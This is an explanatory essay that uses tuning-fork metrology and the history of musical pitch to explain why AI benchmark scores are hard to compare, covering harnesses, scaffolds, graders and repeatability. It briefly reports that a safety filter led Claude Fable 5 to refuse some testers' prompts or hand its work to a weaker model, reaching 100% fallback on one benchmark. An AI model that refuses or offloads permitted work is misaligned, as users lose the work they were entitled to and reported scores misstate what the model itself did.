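# Pitch standards, reference conditions and the comparability of AI benchmark scores

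## What makes two measurements comparable?

A pitch standard is an agreed frequency for one musical note, almost always the A above middle C, that an orchestra tunes to. An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which companies and researchers use to compare AI models. Both help people in different places make comparisons, but people can mistakenly assume that two measurements are the same because they share a name.

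Suppose the orchestras in two concert halls each tune to an oboe's "A", which is 422.5 vibrations a second in one hall and 440 in the other. Each orchestra is in tune with itself, but a singer who learned a part in the first hall will find every note higher in the second.

A table in the trade magazine R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same row for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test in which a model does technical jobs through a computer's command line. Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3 and GPT-5.5 scored 83.4. The OpenAI score is labelled "with Codex CLI", the name of OpenAI's own software for running a model as a coding agent. In some of the Anthropic runs, a safety filter switched the work partway through to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. The 0.9-point gap could come from the models, from the use of Codex CLI, or from the switch to Opus 4.8.

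### The terms metrologists use

Metrology is the science of measurement. The usual authority for its terms is OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), the corrected third edition of a dictionary that eight international bodies maintain jointly (OIML, the International Organization of Legal Metrology, is one of them). Eight of its entries matter most for pitches and AI scores. In plain words:

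| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurand | The exact quantity someone intends to measure, including the conditions that define it | The frequency of a particular steel fork at 15 °C |
| Reference standard | An object or procedure with an agreed value, against which people check other standards | The master fork that a maker keeps for checking the workshop's forks |
| Reference condition | The stated circumstances for comparing results | 15 °C for a fork; a fixed time limit and set of tools for an AI model |
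| Influence quantity | Something other than the measurand that changes the reading | The memory available on the test computer |
| Drift | A gradual change in readings because the instrument itself has altered | A worn fork that no longer gives its old frequency at 15 °C |
| Repeatability | Agreement between repeated measurements by the same people with the same equipment and procedure over a short time | One laboratory runs a benchmark five times in an afternoon |
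| Reproducibility | Agreement when the places, operators and equipment differ | Five laboratories each run it on their own systems |
| Traceability | An unbroken, documented chain of comparisons from a result to a reference | A tuner checks a fork against the maker's, and the maker checks that one against a laboratory's frequency standard |

Most of the trouble starts with the measurand. In OIML's example, the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C. If the room is at 23 °C, even an accurate ruler gives the wrong answer, and someone has to correct for the expansion. The vocabulary also defines "definitional uncertainty" as the uncertainty that remains because the measurand's definition has limited detail. More careful measurement can't reduce the total uncertainty below this level. "Claude Fable 5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1" has plenty of definitional uncertainty, since the phrase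 doesn't specify whether work that Opus 4.8 finished should count.

In the strict sense, an "influence quantity" affects only the measuring instrument, not the thing being measured. When a micrometer measures a rod, the micrometer's temperature is an influence quantity, while the rod's temperature can be part of the measurand. The companion guide on measurement uncertainty uses a looser sense that includes both temperatures. The looser sense is more useful for tuning forks, because a warm room affects the fork itself.

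OIML defines drift more narrowly than everyday usage does, excluding any change caused by a recognised influence quantity. A steel tuning fork that goes slightly flat in a warm room has therefore not drifted. Its pitch will return when the room cools, unlike that of a fork that has rusted or been filed.

The word "standard" is ambiguous, because English uses it for both a written specification and the object one measures against. French calls the document a *norme* and the object an *étalon*. "A 440" on paper is a *norme*, and a tuning fork stamped 440 is an *étalon*. A country can adopt the *norme* while its forks sound at a different pitch.

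People also confuse repeatability with reproducibility, which can make results look more reliable than they are. The International Association of Geoanalysts' *Precision*, a guide for chemists who analyse rocks, illustrates the difference with an example. A laboratory that measures one sample repeatedly in an afternoon learns its repeatability. If it spreads the measurements over six months, it learns its intermediate precision. To learn the reproducibility of the technique, it has to send the sample to ten other laboratories. Repeatability gives the most optimistic figure because the conditions have had the least chance to change. An AI company that reruns its own test on its own machines and reports a small error bar has shown repeatability, but it hasn't shown that anyone else would get the same score.

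Two results for the same kind of quantity are comparable if both are traceable to the same reference, even if their values are far apart. In OIML's example, the distance from the Earth to the Moon and the distance from Paris to London are comparable because both trace back to the metre. Whether two results *agree* is a separate question, called compatibility, which laboratories assess with formal statistics. The two halls' frequencies are therefore comparable, although they disagree. The note name "A" can't be compared between the halls because the name alone isn't traceable to a shared reference.

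A fourth edition of the vocabulary is in preparation. The joint committee that writes it agreed in January 2026 to put the final draft to its member organisations for a six-month vote, according to the minutes, JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026). The front page of the draft, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), shows that two of those members set their own ballot for 21 April to 14 July. No result was public by early December, so the third edition is still the one to cite. The draft keeps all eight terms in the table. It also keeps the old definition of measurement uncertainty, because the committee's two working groups could not agree on a new one. The group responsible for uncertainty held a workshop on AI in November 2025, and one conclusion was that metrologists and AI researchers need a shared terminology.

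### Hertz and cents

One hertz (Hz) is one vibration a second, so the two halls' As are at 422.5 Hz and 440 Hz, 17.5 Hz apart. That difference is a poor guide to what a listener hears, because listeners judge musical intervals by the ratio between frequencies. Doubling the frequency of any note, for example, raises it by an octave.

Cents measure the ratio. The modern keyboard divides the octave into twelve equal semitones and each semitone into 100 cents, which makes 1,200 cents to the octave. The interval between two frequencies is

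1200 × log₂(f₂ / f₁)

The ratio of the two halls' pitches is 440 / 422.5, or 1.0414. Its base-2 logarithm is about 0.0586, which multiplied by 1,200 gives 70 cents, or seven-tenths of a semitone. An octave higher, the same two orchestras would play 845 Hz and 880 Hz, which doubles the gap in hertz but leaves it at 70 cents.

Seventy cents is more than half a semitone, so the first hall's A is closer to the second hall's A flat (415.3 Hz) than to its A (440 Hz).

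### What happens when someone runs a benchmark

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test of programming in which each task is a real problem report from a public software project. The test software turns the report into a prompt, the text given to the model, and the model returns an answer, in this case a change to the project's code. A grader then checks the answer. Here the grader is a program that runs the project's own tests, and the answer passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others. The software reports the share of tasks passed, so 400 passes out of 500 tasks is a score of 80%.

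A benchmark's grader can be a program, a person or another AI model, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists the weaknesses of each: programs reject valid answers in an unexpected form, people are slow and expensive, and AI models can give different verdicts on the same answer. Scores also depend on what the grader checks. If a model says it has booked a flight but the airline's database holds no reservation, a grader that reads only the conversation will disagree with one that checks the database.

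Scores also depend on the number of attempts and how the results are combined. Models give different answers on different runs, so testers often try each task several times, and they can combine the results in more than one way. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. Its chance of succeeding on all three of three attempts is about 42%, and by the same arithmetic, its chance of succeeding at least once in three is about 98%. All three percentages are correct, but they have different measurands, and a table that labels one of them only "score" doesn't show which was measured.

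Unlike a cent, which is the same interval anywhere on the keyboard, a percentage point also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Anthropic points out that once models have solved most of a benchmark, only the hardest tasks remain, so a large improvement in ability can raise the score only slightly.

A benchmark run can involve two pieces of software besides the model. The *harness* gives the model the benchmark's tasks and scores its answers. The *scaffold* gives the model tools and lets it act over many steps as an agent. For example, the scaffold passes on the model's request to open a file, returns the contents, and prompts the model for its next step. A quiz of written questions needs only a harness, while Terminal-Bench needs both.

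Few people keep to this usage. Anthropic writes "evaluation harness" for the first and "agent harness (or scaffold)" for the second. In Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), the scaffold is the model's instructions and tool descriptions, and the harness is the loop that calls the model and carries out its requests. According to the same glossary, many of these terms have no universally accepted definition, and the makers of some products call everything except the model a harness. So when a reporter blames "the harness" for a score, it's worth checking which software they mean.

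### Three reasons why two readings differ

Suppose an orchestra's A measured 435 Hz against a fork ten years ago and measures 440 Hz today. The players may really be playing higher, the hall may have replaced the fork with one of a different value, or someone may have taken one of the readings in a much warmer room. The change could be in the thing measured, the standard, or the conditions. The remedy is different in each case, and we can't tell from the two readings alone which case it is.

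Claude Fable 5 is an example of how the thing measured can change while its name stays the same. It has the same underlying weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) as Claude Mythos 5, but it scored 84.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 where Mythos 5 scored 88.0. R&D World attributes the difference to the safety filter that hands work to Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 also refused some of independent testers' prompts or passed them to the weaker model, and its fallback rate on one benchmark, ProgramBench, was 100%. A ProgramBench score under the name Fable 5 would therefore have been, at least partly, a score for Opus 4.8. The Terminal-Bench score of 84.3 is the right number for someone who wants to know what a customer gets, because the customer gets the filter too, but it is too low for someone who wants to know what the weights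 can do.

Scores can differ widely when the test conditions change. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which a model has to work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves. Its owner, ARC Prize, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it twice in September 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports scores of 62.7% with ARC Prize's own harness, the software that runs the model on the benchmark, and 99.9% with OpenAI's. The model, the benchmark and the tester were the same both times, so the change of harness probably explains the 37-point difference. OpenAI put the 99.9% on its launch page and described the benchmark as saturated.

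Neither figure is necessarily wrong. ARC-AGI-3 requires a model to act over many steps, so "harness" in that headline very likely refers to a scaffold, which can correspond to either the rod or the micrometer in the example. If the measurand is the model's own ability, the scaffold is like the micrometer, so its properties should not affect the result and everyone should use the same one. If the measurand is the model together with the best tools its developer can supply, the scaffold is part of what is being measured, like the rod. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also describes a test in which Astra could write and run its own code. The benchmark measures both whether a model finishes and how few actions it needs compared with people. A model that can try out ideas in code may need fewer actions in the environment, so a change of tools could alter the number of actions the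 benchmark counts.

A benchmark's tasks, answer key and grader together set the standard for its scores, as a tuning fork does for pitch. People change them, often for good reasons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found tasks in one of its own tests where the instructions were to reach a certain threshold but the grader required models to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions lost marks. Correcting such a task improves the benchmark, but scores from before and after the correction then refer to different standards.

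Sometimes the standard and the conditions change at once. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness and could not be reproduced exactly. After Anthropic fixed the bugs and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%. Anthropic does not say how much of the 53-point increase came from the fixes and how much from the new scaffold. Comparing the 95% with another model's older CORE-Bench score would require rerunning that model on the corrected tasks in the less restrictive scaffold.

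## How does temperature change a tuning fork's pitch?

An ordinary steel tuning fork goes flat by about one part in 10,000 for each degree Celsius of warming. A fork's pitch depends on a few properties of the metal, and physicists know how each one responds to heat, so anyone who has noted the temperature can correct for it. The effect of a change in conditions is much harder to work out for a benchmark like CORE-Bench.

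### Why a warm fork goes flat

A fork has two prongs joined at a bend, and each prong vibrates much like a bar clamped at one end. Its frequency, f, follows

f ∝ (a / L²) × √(E / ρ)

where a is the prong's thickness in the direction it swings, L is its length, ρ is the density of the metal, and E is the metal's stiffness (strictly, Young's modulus, which measures how hard the material is to stretch). Acoustics Today (2020) prints the same formula with the thickness folded into a factor for the prong's shape. A prong twice as long, with everything else equal, sounds two octaves lower.

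Warming the fork changes all four quantities. Suppose that for each degree the metal expands by a small fraction α in every direction, and its stiffness changes by a fraction β, which is negative for steel. Then:

- The prong gets thicker by α, which raises the frequency by α.
- It gets longer by α, and because the formula divides by L squared, this lowers the frequency by 2α.
- Its volume grows by 3α while its mass stays the same, so its density falls by 3α. Density is on the bottom of a fraction inside a square root, so this raises the frequency by 3α/2.
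- The change in stiffness, also inside the square root, contributes β/2.

Adding these up gives

fractional change in frequency per degree = (β + α) / 2

A warm fork goes flat because its steel gets less stiff, and this effect determines the sign of α. The prongs also get longer, which alone would lower the pitch, but expansion as a whole makes the fork slightly sharper. The US patent *Method of adjusting the temperature coefficent of resonators* also attributes the drop in pitch to the loss of elasticity, which outweighs the rise in frequency from expansion in most fork materials.

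For steel we can put rough numbers on the two effects. A typical carbon steel expands by about 12 parts per million per °C, which by itself would raise the pitch by 6 parts per million. Careful measurements, described below, show a net fall of about 112 parts per million. The softening must therefore account for a fall of about 118, roughly twenty times the effect of the expansion. (Some alloys behave differently. Later makers of precision forks fixed carbon steel to a nickel alloy that gets stiffer as it warms, so that the two changes nearly cancelled.)

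### How large is the effect?

The best early measurement came from Rudolph Koenig, a Paris instrument maker whose forks many physicists used. For *Untersuchungen über die Schwingungen einer Normalstimmgabel* (1880), Koenig built a clock regulated by a 64 Hz tuning fork instead of a pendulum. If the fork slowed down, the clock lost time, so he could measure a tiny change in pitch by counting the seconds lost against a good chronometer.

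Koenig took readings from July to December 1879 and kept 48 daytime series, at temperatures from about 3 to 26 °C. Each degree of warming slowed the clock by 0.403 seconds an hour, so the fork's frequency fell by 0.0112% per °C. The series above 21 °C gave 0.400 seconds and those below 19 °C gave 0.404, so one coefficient is enough over ordinary room temperatures.

Alexander Ellis, Hermann von Helmholtz's English translator, used a smaller figure of 1 part in 21,000 per °F, or about 0.009% per °C, in *The History of Musical Pitch* (1880). The modern figure in Acoustics Today is 0.01% per °C. Ellis received Koenig's result just in time to add a postscript, in which he converted it to 1 part in 16,097 per °F and tried both coefficients on one of Koenig's older forks. Corrected to 59 °F, the fork's pitch was 256.29 Hz with Ellis's coefficient and 256.32 Hz with Koenig's. Ellis's own average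 for forks of that model was 256.28 Hz, but individual forks ranged from 256.14 to 256.38 Hz, so the comparison doesn't show which coefficient is better. The 0.03 Hz difference is about a fifth of a cent at that pitch, which is too small to matter to a musician.

Koenig also found that a thermometer beside a fork may not show the fork's own temperature, because the fork can take hours to adjust to the air around it. A 256 Hz fork that he heated until it was 2 Hz flat recovered 1 Hz in five and a half minutes but took more than two hours to recover completely. The clock's fork once took four and a half hours to warm up after a cold night. Holding a fork for about a minute lowered its pitch by 0.25 Hz, as much as warming the whole fork by almost 9 °C. Ellis therefore advised experimenters to put wood or paper between the fork and their fingers, and not to strike it hard or often, because every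 blow warms it slightly.

One of Koenig's arguments is weaker than the measurements. Koenig tuned pairs of thick and thin forks to the same note, heated them together, and found that the thick fork always went flatter than the thin one, which Koenig took as proof that elasticity matters more than length. The conclusion is right, but the formula above predicts no difference between the two forks, because thickness and length cancel out of the coefficient. Koenig sounded the forks after taking them out of the heated box, and noticed that the thin one cooled faster. That would have exaggerated the difference, though it may not explain all of it.

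### Organ pipes and wind instruments go sharp

In an organ pipe, a column of air vibrates at a frequency proportional to the speed of sound divided by the column's length. The speed of sound rises with the square root of the air's absolute temperature. At 59 °F the air is about 519 Fahrenheit degrees above absolute zero, so one more degree raises the speed, and the pitch, by half of 1/519, or about 1 part in 1,040. The pipe also gets longer, but by too little to matter.

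Ellis used a rule of thumb that gives nearly the same answer. He added 4% to the frequency, divided by 1,000, and multiplied by the number of degrees Fahrenheit. For other wind instruments, Encyclopedia Britannica's *Musical Pitch* (1911) gives a rise of about half a vibration per °F, which at A 435 is also close to 1 part in 1,000.

Suppose a fork and an organ pipe both give A 435 at 59 °F (15 °C), and the room warms to 68 °F (20 °C). With Ellis's figures:

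- The fork falls by 435 × 9 / 21,000, or 0.19 Hz, to about 434.8.
- The pipe rises by 435 × 1.04 / 1,000 × 9, or 4.07 Hz, to about 439.1.

The pipe's pitch has moved about 22 times as far as the fork's, in the opposite direction (about 17 times with Koenig's coefficient). The fork is less than 1 cent flat and the pipe is 16 cents sharp. A fork can therefore be an excellent reference in a warm hall while wind instruments that were tuned to it in the cold play well above it.

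The organ at Durham Cathedral gave Ellis a good test of the pipe rule, because the organ builder Henry Willis had rebuilt it to the pitch of a standard pipe. Ellis measured the organ at 44 °F and the standard pipe at 61.5 °F. Calculating back from the published results gives raw readings more than 8 Hz apart. After Ellis corrected both to 59 °F, they were 444.7 and 445.2 Hz, a difference of 0.5 Hz.

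The rule has limits because the wind from the bellows can be colder than the air around the pipes, and different parts of a large organ can be at different temperatures, which puts them out of tune with each other. Wind pressure is another influence quantity. The Paris organ builder Aristide Cavaillé-Coll found that raising it from under 3 inches of water to 4 inches sharpened a pipe by about 1 part in 180, the same effect as 5 °F of warming.

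### The Covent Garden organ

At the start of the 1879 season, the organ at London's Covent Garden opera house was at A 445.6, the pitch of the organist's fork. During a performance, Alfred Hipkins of the piano makers Broadwood measured the A the organ gave the band for tuning and found 449.7. Ellis attributed the rise to the heat of the theatre.

The pipe rule gives a rise of about 0.46 Hz per degree Fahrenheit at this pitch, so a rise of 4.1 Hz implies that the organ had warmed by about 9 °F, or 5 °C, since it was tuned. This is believable for a full theatre. Ellis doesn't record the temperature at which the tuner worked, so we can't infer how hot the theatre was.

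Heat explains the 1878 readings less completely. The organ's tuning fork gave only 441.2 that year, yet Hipkins measured the orchestra in July at 449.9. Warming alone would explain the difference only if the temperature had risen by about 19 °F. The organist told Ellis that the oboe, bassoon and flute could not play at the lower pitch, so some of the difference probably came from the instruments. The 1879 reading is better evidence about temperature because Hipkins took it while the organ was sounding.

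### Correcting for temperature

Someone who knows the temperature of a warm fork or pipe can correct its pitch without waiting for it to cool. Ellis corrected pitches to 59 °F (15 °C), the temperature in the French legal definition of 1859. The correction is small for forks. Johann Heinrich Scheibler, a German silk manufacturer who made very accurate sets of forks, worked at 69 °F, so Ellis lists Scheibler's A 440 as 440.2.

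For organs, the temperature correction can be larger than the differences a historian is trying to study. In June 1877 the organist of Norwich Cathedral tuned a fork to the organ and sent it without stating the temperature. A fork's pitch changes little with temperature, so this one kept nearly the pitch the organ had that day. Ellis measured the fork at A 431.6, but a pipe from the same organ later gave 427.2 at 59 °F. He pointed out that the two would agree if the cathedral had been at 69 °F when the organist tuned the fork. That is plausible for June, but nobody can check it.

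Ellis had to guess temperatures for some older measurements too. In the 18th century Robert Smith of Trinity College, Cambridge, measured one note of the college organ at 508 Hz when it was "cold", 524 when it was "temperate or thereabouts" and 536 when it was "pretty hot", a range of 93 cents, or nearly a semitone. Ellis showed that all three readings reduce to between 528 and 529 Hz if the temperatures were 21, 50.5 and 72 °F. But he chose those temperatures to make the readings agree, and 21 °F is very cold for the inside of a chapel. Smith's method could also be wrong by 4 or 5 vibrations. The agreement therefore shows only that temperature could explain the range.

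Stamping a fork with the temperature at which it is accurate prevents guesswork. Koenig's old standard fork was marked with the equivalent of "256 Hz" but no temperature. He had meant it to be right at 20 °C, but measurement with the new clock gave 256.18 Hz at that temperature, and the fork was right only at 26.2 °C. Koenig still considered the fork usable. Experimenters rarely work at exactly the temperature a fork was made for, so they have to make a correction anyway, and it makes little difference whether they start from 20 or 26.2 °C as long as they know which. For a 256 Hz fork, the correction is 0.0286 Hz per degree, added if the room is colder than the stated temperature and subtracted if it is warmer. Acoustics Today reports that Koenig later stamped some precision forks with the temperature at which they were accurate.

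Koenig also made a fork that users could correct for temperature without arithmetic. Each prong had a small weighted disc, with marks for temperatures from 5 to 35 °C. The user turned the discs to the room's temperature, and the fork gave 256 Hz.

### Rust and filing

A temperature correction cannot recover the original pitch of a fork that has lost metal. Ellis deliberately rusted three forks to learn how far old, rusty ones could be trusted. In the first trial, the forks spent 48 hours in water and then dried for a day. In the second, Ellis soaked and dried them repeatedly, rubbed off a large quantity of rust with soft paper, and oiled them.

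| Part under water | Original pitch (Hz) | After first trial | After second trial | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of the prongs | 518.77 | 518.79 | 518.44 | −0.06% |
| The bend | 528.20 | 527.90 | 526.30 | −0.36% |
| Whole fork | 258.77 | 258.63 | 257.72 | −0.41% |

Rust at the bend caused almost all the drop in pitch. The metal there provides most of the prong's stiffness, which rust reduces by thinning it, while metal at the tips acts mostly as weight. The largest drop in frequency was 0.41%, or about 7 cents. By Ellis's coefficient, a clean fork would have to warm by about 85 °F to go equally flat.

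Ellis concluded that rust would ruin a fork for precise measurement but hardly matter for the history of pitch, where the differences are much larger. Some of Scheibler's forks support this. They were found very rusty in a lumber room in his former home in 1879, more than forty years after he had measured them. One had fallen from 441.1 to 439.9 Hz, another from 441.8 to 440.9 Hz, and a third from 443.2 to 442.8 Hz. The first had fallen the most, by 0.27%, but someone had apparently also bent it, so rust may not explain the whole drop.

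Makers tune forks by filing them, which also changes the pitch permanently. Filing heats the fork and, Ellis thought, disturbs the structure of the metal, so a newly filed fork needs days or sometimes weeks to settle. Its pitch often rises by a few tenths of a hertz as it cools. If a maker stops filing when a still-warm copy matches the original, the copy will end up too sharp. Ellis found this often enough to recommend comparing every copy with its original again after it had rested.

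## Why did orchestras play at different pitches?

Nobody had fixed a frequency for A, so musicians took their pitch from the local organ, which depended on the ruler its builder used. The oldest organs that Ellis studied had As more than five semitones apart, from 374.2 Hz at a hospice in Lille to 505.8 Hz at Halberstadt Cathedral in Germany. Heat and rust, by comparison, change a steel fork's pitch by only a few cents. Pitches in much of Europe moved closer together in the 18th century. In the 19th, the pitch of some leading orchestras rose by more than a semitone, mostly because of their wind instruments.

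### The organ builder's foot

Builders named organ pipes by length. Middle C was the "two-foot" C, the C below it "four-foot" and the C above it "one-foot". By the 19th century these names were only labels, but François Bédos, a French monk who published a treatise on organ building in 1766, had made the four-foot pipe four French feet long. Ellis suggested that builders kept to whole feet because they could hardly get their men to work to any other measure.

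A pipe 6% longer than another of the same proportions sounds about a semitone lower, and the foot varied by much more than 6%. The last column follows from the lengths:

| Foot | Length | Pitch of an organ built to it |
|---|---|---|
| French | 325 mm | Lowest of the five |
| Rhenish | 314 mm | 60 cents above the French |
| English | 305 mm | 110 cents above |
| Bavarian | 292 mm | 185 cents above |
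| Saxon | 283 mm | 240 cents above |

Real organs roughly fit this. Bédos's dimensions give an A of 376.6 Hz. Ellis found only one English organ with its C pipes at whole feet, at Trinity College, Cambridge. Its A was 395.2 Hz in 1759, which is 83 cents sharper than Bédos's, while the difference between the two rulers predicts 110 cents. Robert Smith's method was rough, which could account for about 20 cents of the shortfall, and pipe width and wind pressure also affect pitch.

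A builder also had to decide which key would sound the one-foot pipe. In England that pipe gave about 474 Hz, and Ellis found it on four different notes:

- On A, which makes the organ's A 474.1. Bernhard Schmidt's organ at Durham Cathedral began this way.
- On B flat, which makes A 441.7, Schmidt's later and lower pitch.
- On B, which makes A about 423. Samuel Green built organs like this in the late 18th century.
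- On C, which makes A 395.2, as at Trinity.

Organs with pipes cut to the same ruler could differ in pitch by three semitones. Changing an organ's pitch was also fairly simple. Trinity's organ was tuned to 441.7 Hz until someone shifted the pipes so that the D key played the old C pipe. A builder lowered the organ at St Paul's Cathedral by a semitone in the same way, but people disliked the result, and the pipes were moved back some years later.

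One author recommended both a very low pitch and a very high one. Arnolt Schlick, organist to the Count Palatine, wrote in 1511 that an organ should suit the singers and spare the organist awkward black keys. He gave the length of a pipe, about 6½ Rhenish feet, and advised using it for low F on a smaller organ but for the C below that on a larger one. Ellis had the pipe made. It implies A 377 if it is an F, and A 504 if it is a C. (Schlick gave no width or wind pressure, so Ellis had to choose both.)

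Organists also had to play with other instruments. A prince's musicians often performed both in his chapel and in his private rooms, and they preferred a different pitch in the private rooms. They generally kept the two pitches a recognised musical interval apart so that the organist could transpose. The organ of St Jacobi in Hamburg had one stop a minor third flatter than the others, so the organist could sometimes join the band without transposing. When Ellis enquired, string players in Seville still slackened their strings to play with the cathedral organ, and wind players added pieces to their instruments.

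### Did Europe have a "mean pitch"?

The German composer Michael Praetorius complained in 1619 that organs, even in large cities, were too high or too low. He printed a drawing of a pipe at the proper pitch. Ellis had a pipe built from the drawing, after adding 1.5% to the dimensions because the paper had shrunk. Its A was 421.1 Hz at a lower wind pressure, 424.2 Hz at a medium one and 428.0 Hz at a higher one.

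Ellis came to believe that most of Europe had used roughly the same pitch for two centuries. His table has 63 pitches between A 415 and A 430, including the Seville organ at 419.6, two old pitch pipes from a bell foundry in Padua at 425.2, and the fork of Mozart's piano maker, Stein, at 421.6. The average of the 63 is 422.5, the same as a fork that Handel is supposed to have owned. Ellis called this the "mean pitch" and thought that composers from Purcell to Beethoven had written for it.

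The match with Handel's fork is much weaker evidence than it seems, because pitches scattered evenly between 415 and 430 would also average 422.5. The fact that 63 pitches fall within 61 cents of each other is stronger evidence, but they aren't all independent measurements. Two are from copies of the same lost fork. Ellis had no measurements for the old organs of Westminster Abbey and Bath Abbey. He listed both as 422.5 because the organ builder who had sharpened them remembered them as "flat".

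The two famous forks have uncertain histories too. According to the inscription on its box, Handel left his fork at London's Foundling Hospital when *Messiah* was performed there in 1751. A secretary of the hospital later gave it away, and he thought the Handel story might be apocryphal. Encyclopedia Britannica describes the fork only as attributed to Handel. Stein's fork passed to his son-in-law, and Ellis measured a copy of it. These problems cast little doubt on the frequencies, since forks keep their pitch well, but we can't be sure who tuned to them or for which performances.

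Arthur Mendel, an American musicologist who reissued Ellis's history in 1968, made a similar objection. Gribenski (2021) recounts in *Words and Numbers* that Mendel thought Ellis had chosen evidence that was acoustically reliable but historically irrelevant, and that it pointed to many pitches, not one. Mendel also complained that the figures were more precise than any ear or musical practice. This second complaint is a little unfair, because Ellis knew that nobody could hear a tenth of a hertz in a melody and said he kept the decimals to avoid putting pitches in the wrong group.

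The fullest later study is Bruce Haynes's *A History of Performing Pitch* (2002). Haynes collected the pitches of almost 1,400 surviving instruments, along with orders, payment records and letters, and sorted the pitches into bands about a semitone wide. One band, from A 409 to A 427, covers most of Ellis's mean pitch. Haynes agrees that this level was common, but dates its general adoption to between 1700 and 1730, after new French woodwind instruments had spread a lower pitch across Europe. His chapter on the next forty years has "diversity of pitches" in its title. The two centuries of near-uniform pitch that Ellis described therefore look much too long.

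Haynes also found several pitches in use at once in the same town. Cornetts, curved wooden wind instruments, stayed near A 464 for generations. In some of Bach's performances the strings, organ and woodwind each had a different A, so the players read from parts in different keys to make the notes agree. The names of the standards are little help in identifying the pitch, because in 17th-century Germany *Chorton* (choir pitch) was lower than *Cammerton* (chamber pitch), but the two words swapped meanings after the French instruments arrived.

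Old wind instruments are hard to use as evidence of past pitch, because the player affects the pitch. Charles Delezenne, a physicist in Lille, had been collecting old flutes to measure, but gave up after finding that the first flautist at the city's theatre could move the pitch of one flute by more than a semitone with his lips and breath. Haynes had advice from people who make and play copies of such instruments, and a band a semitone wide leaves some room for error. But an instrument near the edge of a band could still easily belong in the next one.

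Montagu explains in *Why Differing Pitch Standards?* that musicians now play Bach at A 415 chiefly because it is almost exactly a semitone below 440, so a keyboard player can transpose to it. This pitch isn't a measured average either, and Handel's tuning fork is 31 cents above it.

### How far did pitch rise?

Ellis collected these later figures, with the Paris one for 1829 taken from the clearer copy of his table by Blood, in *music theory online*:

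| Place | Date | A (Hz) | Cents from 422.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| London Philharmonic | 1813 | 423.7 | +5 |
| | about 1828 | 433.2 | +43 |
| | 1846–54 | 452.5 | +119 |
| | 1874 | 454.7 | +127 |
| Paris Opera | 1810 | 423.0 | +2 |
| | 1824 | 425.8 | +13 |
| | 1829 | 440.0 | +70 |
| | 1858 | 448.0 | +101 |
| Vienna | 1780 | 421.6 | −4 |
| | 1823 | 437.5 | +60 |
| | 1834 | 440.0 | +70 |
| | before 1859 | 456.1 | +132 |
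| Steinway, New York | 1879 | 457.2 | +137 |

The early rows are the least reliable. The Philharmonic's first fork is lost, and it was tuned to C rather than A. Ellis measured a copy at 506.8 Hz and calculated the A by assuming meantone temperament, an older way of spacing the notes within the octave. In modern equal temperament, the same C gives an A of 426.2 Hz, 10 cents higher than his figure. Blood's table uses equal temperament throughout, so it lists some of the oldest organs as about 10 cents sharper than Ellis's table does, even though nobody has remeasured them.

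The 1810 figure for Paris comes from a flautist named Drouet, and Ellis couldn't find out how Drouet got it. Encyclopedia Britannica calls the Vienna measurements for 1823 and 1834 doubtful. Sources also disagree about when the Philharmonic went up to 433.2. Ellis's 1880 history gives about 1828, Britannica gives 1834 or a few years earlier, and Blood reports that Ellis later gave about 1820. These doubts don't change the main result, because errors of 10 cents, or of ten years, are small next to a rise of 122 cents in six decades. The Philharmonic's mid-century figure is much better evidence than a single fork, since it is an average of observations by Hipkins.

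In 1858 the composer Hector Berlioz worked out that if pitch kept climbing by a semitone every fifty years, it would be an octave higher by 2458. Gribenski notes that many people at the time believed pitch would rise endlessly, and that later scholars have challenged the idea. London's figures don't fit it well. The Philharmonic's pitch rose 38 cents between 1813 and about 1828 and about 75 more by mid-century, but only 8 more by 1874.

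According to McGee Flutes, a flute maker's website that has plotted the English records by date, low pitch stayed in use in England throughout the century, even as the Philharmonic's pitch rose. It was probably the ordinary standard in homes. High pitch seems to have been used mainly at the Philharmonic concerts and, later, by military bands. A history that relies on the most famous orchestras will therefore exaggerate how much the pitch of music in general rose.

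### What pushed it up?

According to the usual story, Tsar Alexander of Russia gave a new set of instruments by the Viennese maker Stephan Koch to the band of an Austrian regiment around the time of the Congress of Vienna. He was the regiment's honorary colonel. The instruments were sharper than normal, and the band became famous for its brilliant tone. In 1820 a second regiment got instruments that were sharper still. Vienna's theatres borrowed military bands for big operas, but could now use only one of the city's three regimental bands, so they eventually raised their own pitch.

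The mechanism is believable, but the evidence for it is second-hand. Ellis took the story from an article that Anton Schindler published in 1855, about forty years after the event, and from a letter that the head of the Prague Conservatoire sent to a French commission. Encyclopedia Britannica dates the Congress to 1816, although it ended in 1815.

The gift may not have started the rise, either. Ellis thought that mean pitch had gone unchallenged in Austria until 1816. He believed the same of Paris, but only by dismissing a Conservatoire fork from 1812 that gave A 439.5, which he called an "individual freak", and two laboratory measurements from 1815 at 438.2 and 444.5. According to Haynes, pitch in Vienna rose gradually before 1816 and was already between 428 and 452 by the 1780s. If Haynes is right, the regiments sped up a change that was already under way in Mozart's lifetime, and Stein's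 fork is a poor guide to the pitch Mozart's orchestras used.

A single player could change the pitch of a whole orchestra. In 1821 the Dresden flautist Fürstenau bought a sharp flute, also from Koch, and according to Carl Näke, a singing teacher there, such flutes raised the orchestra's pitch. The rise was small, though, and the conductor's fork was still only at A 435 in 1826.

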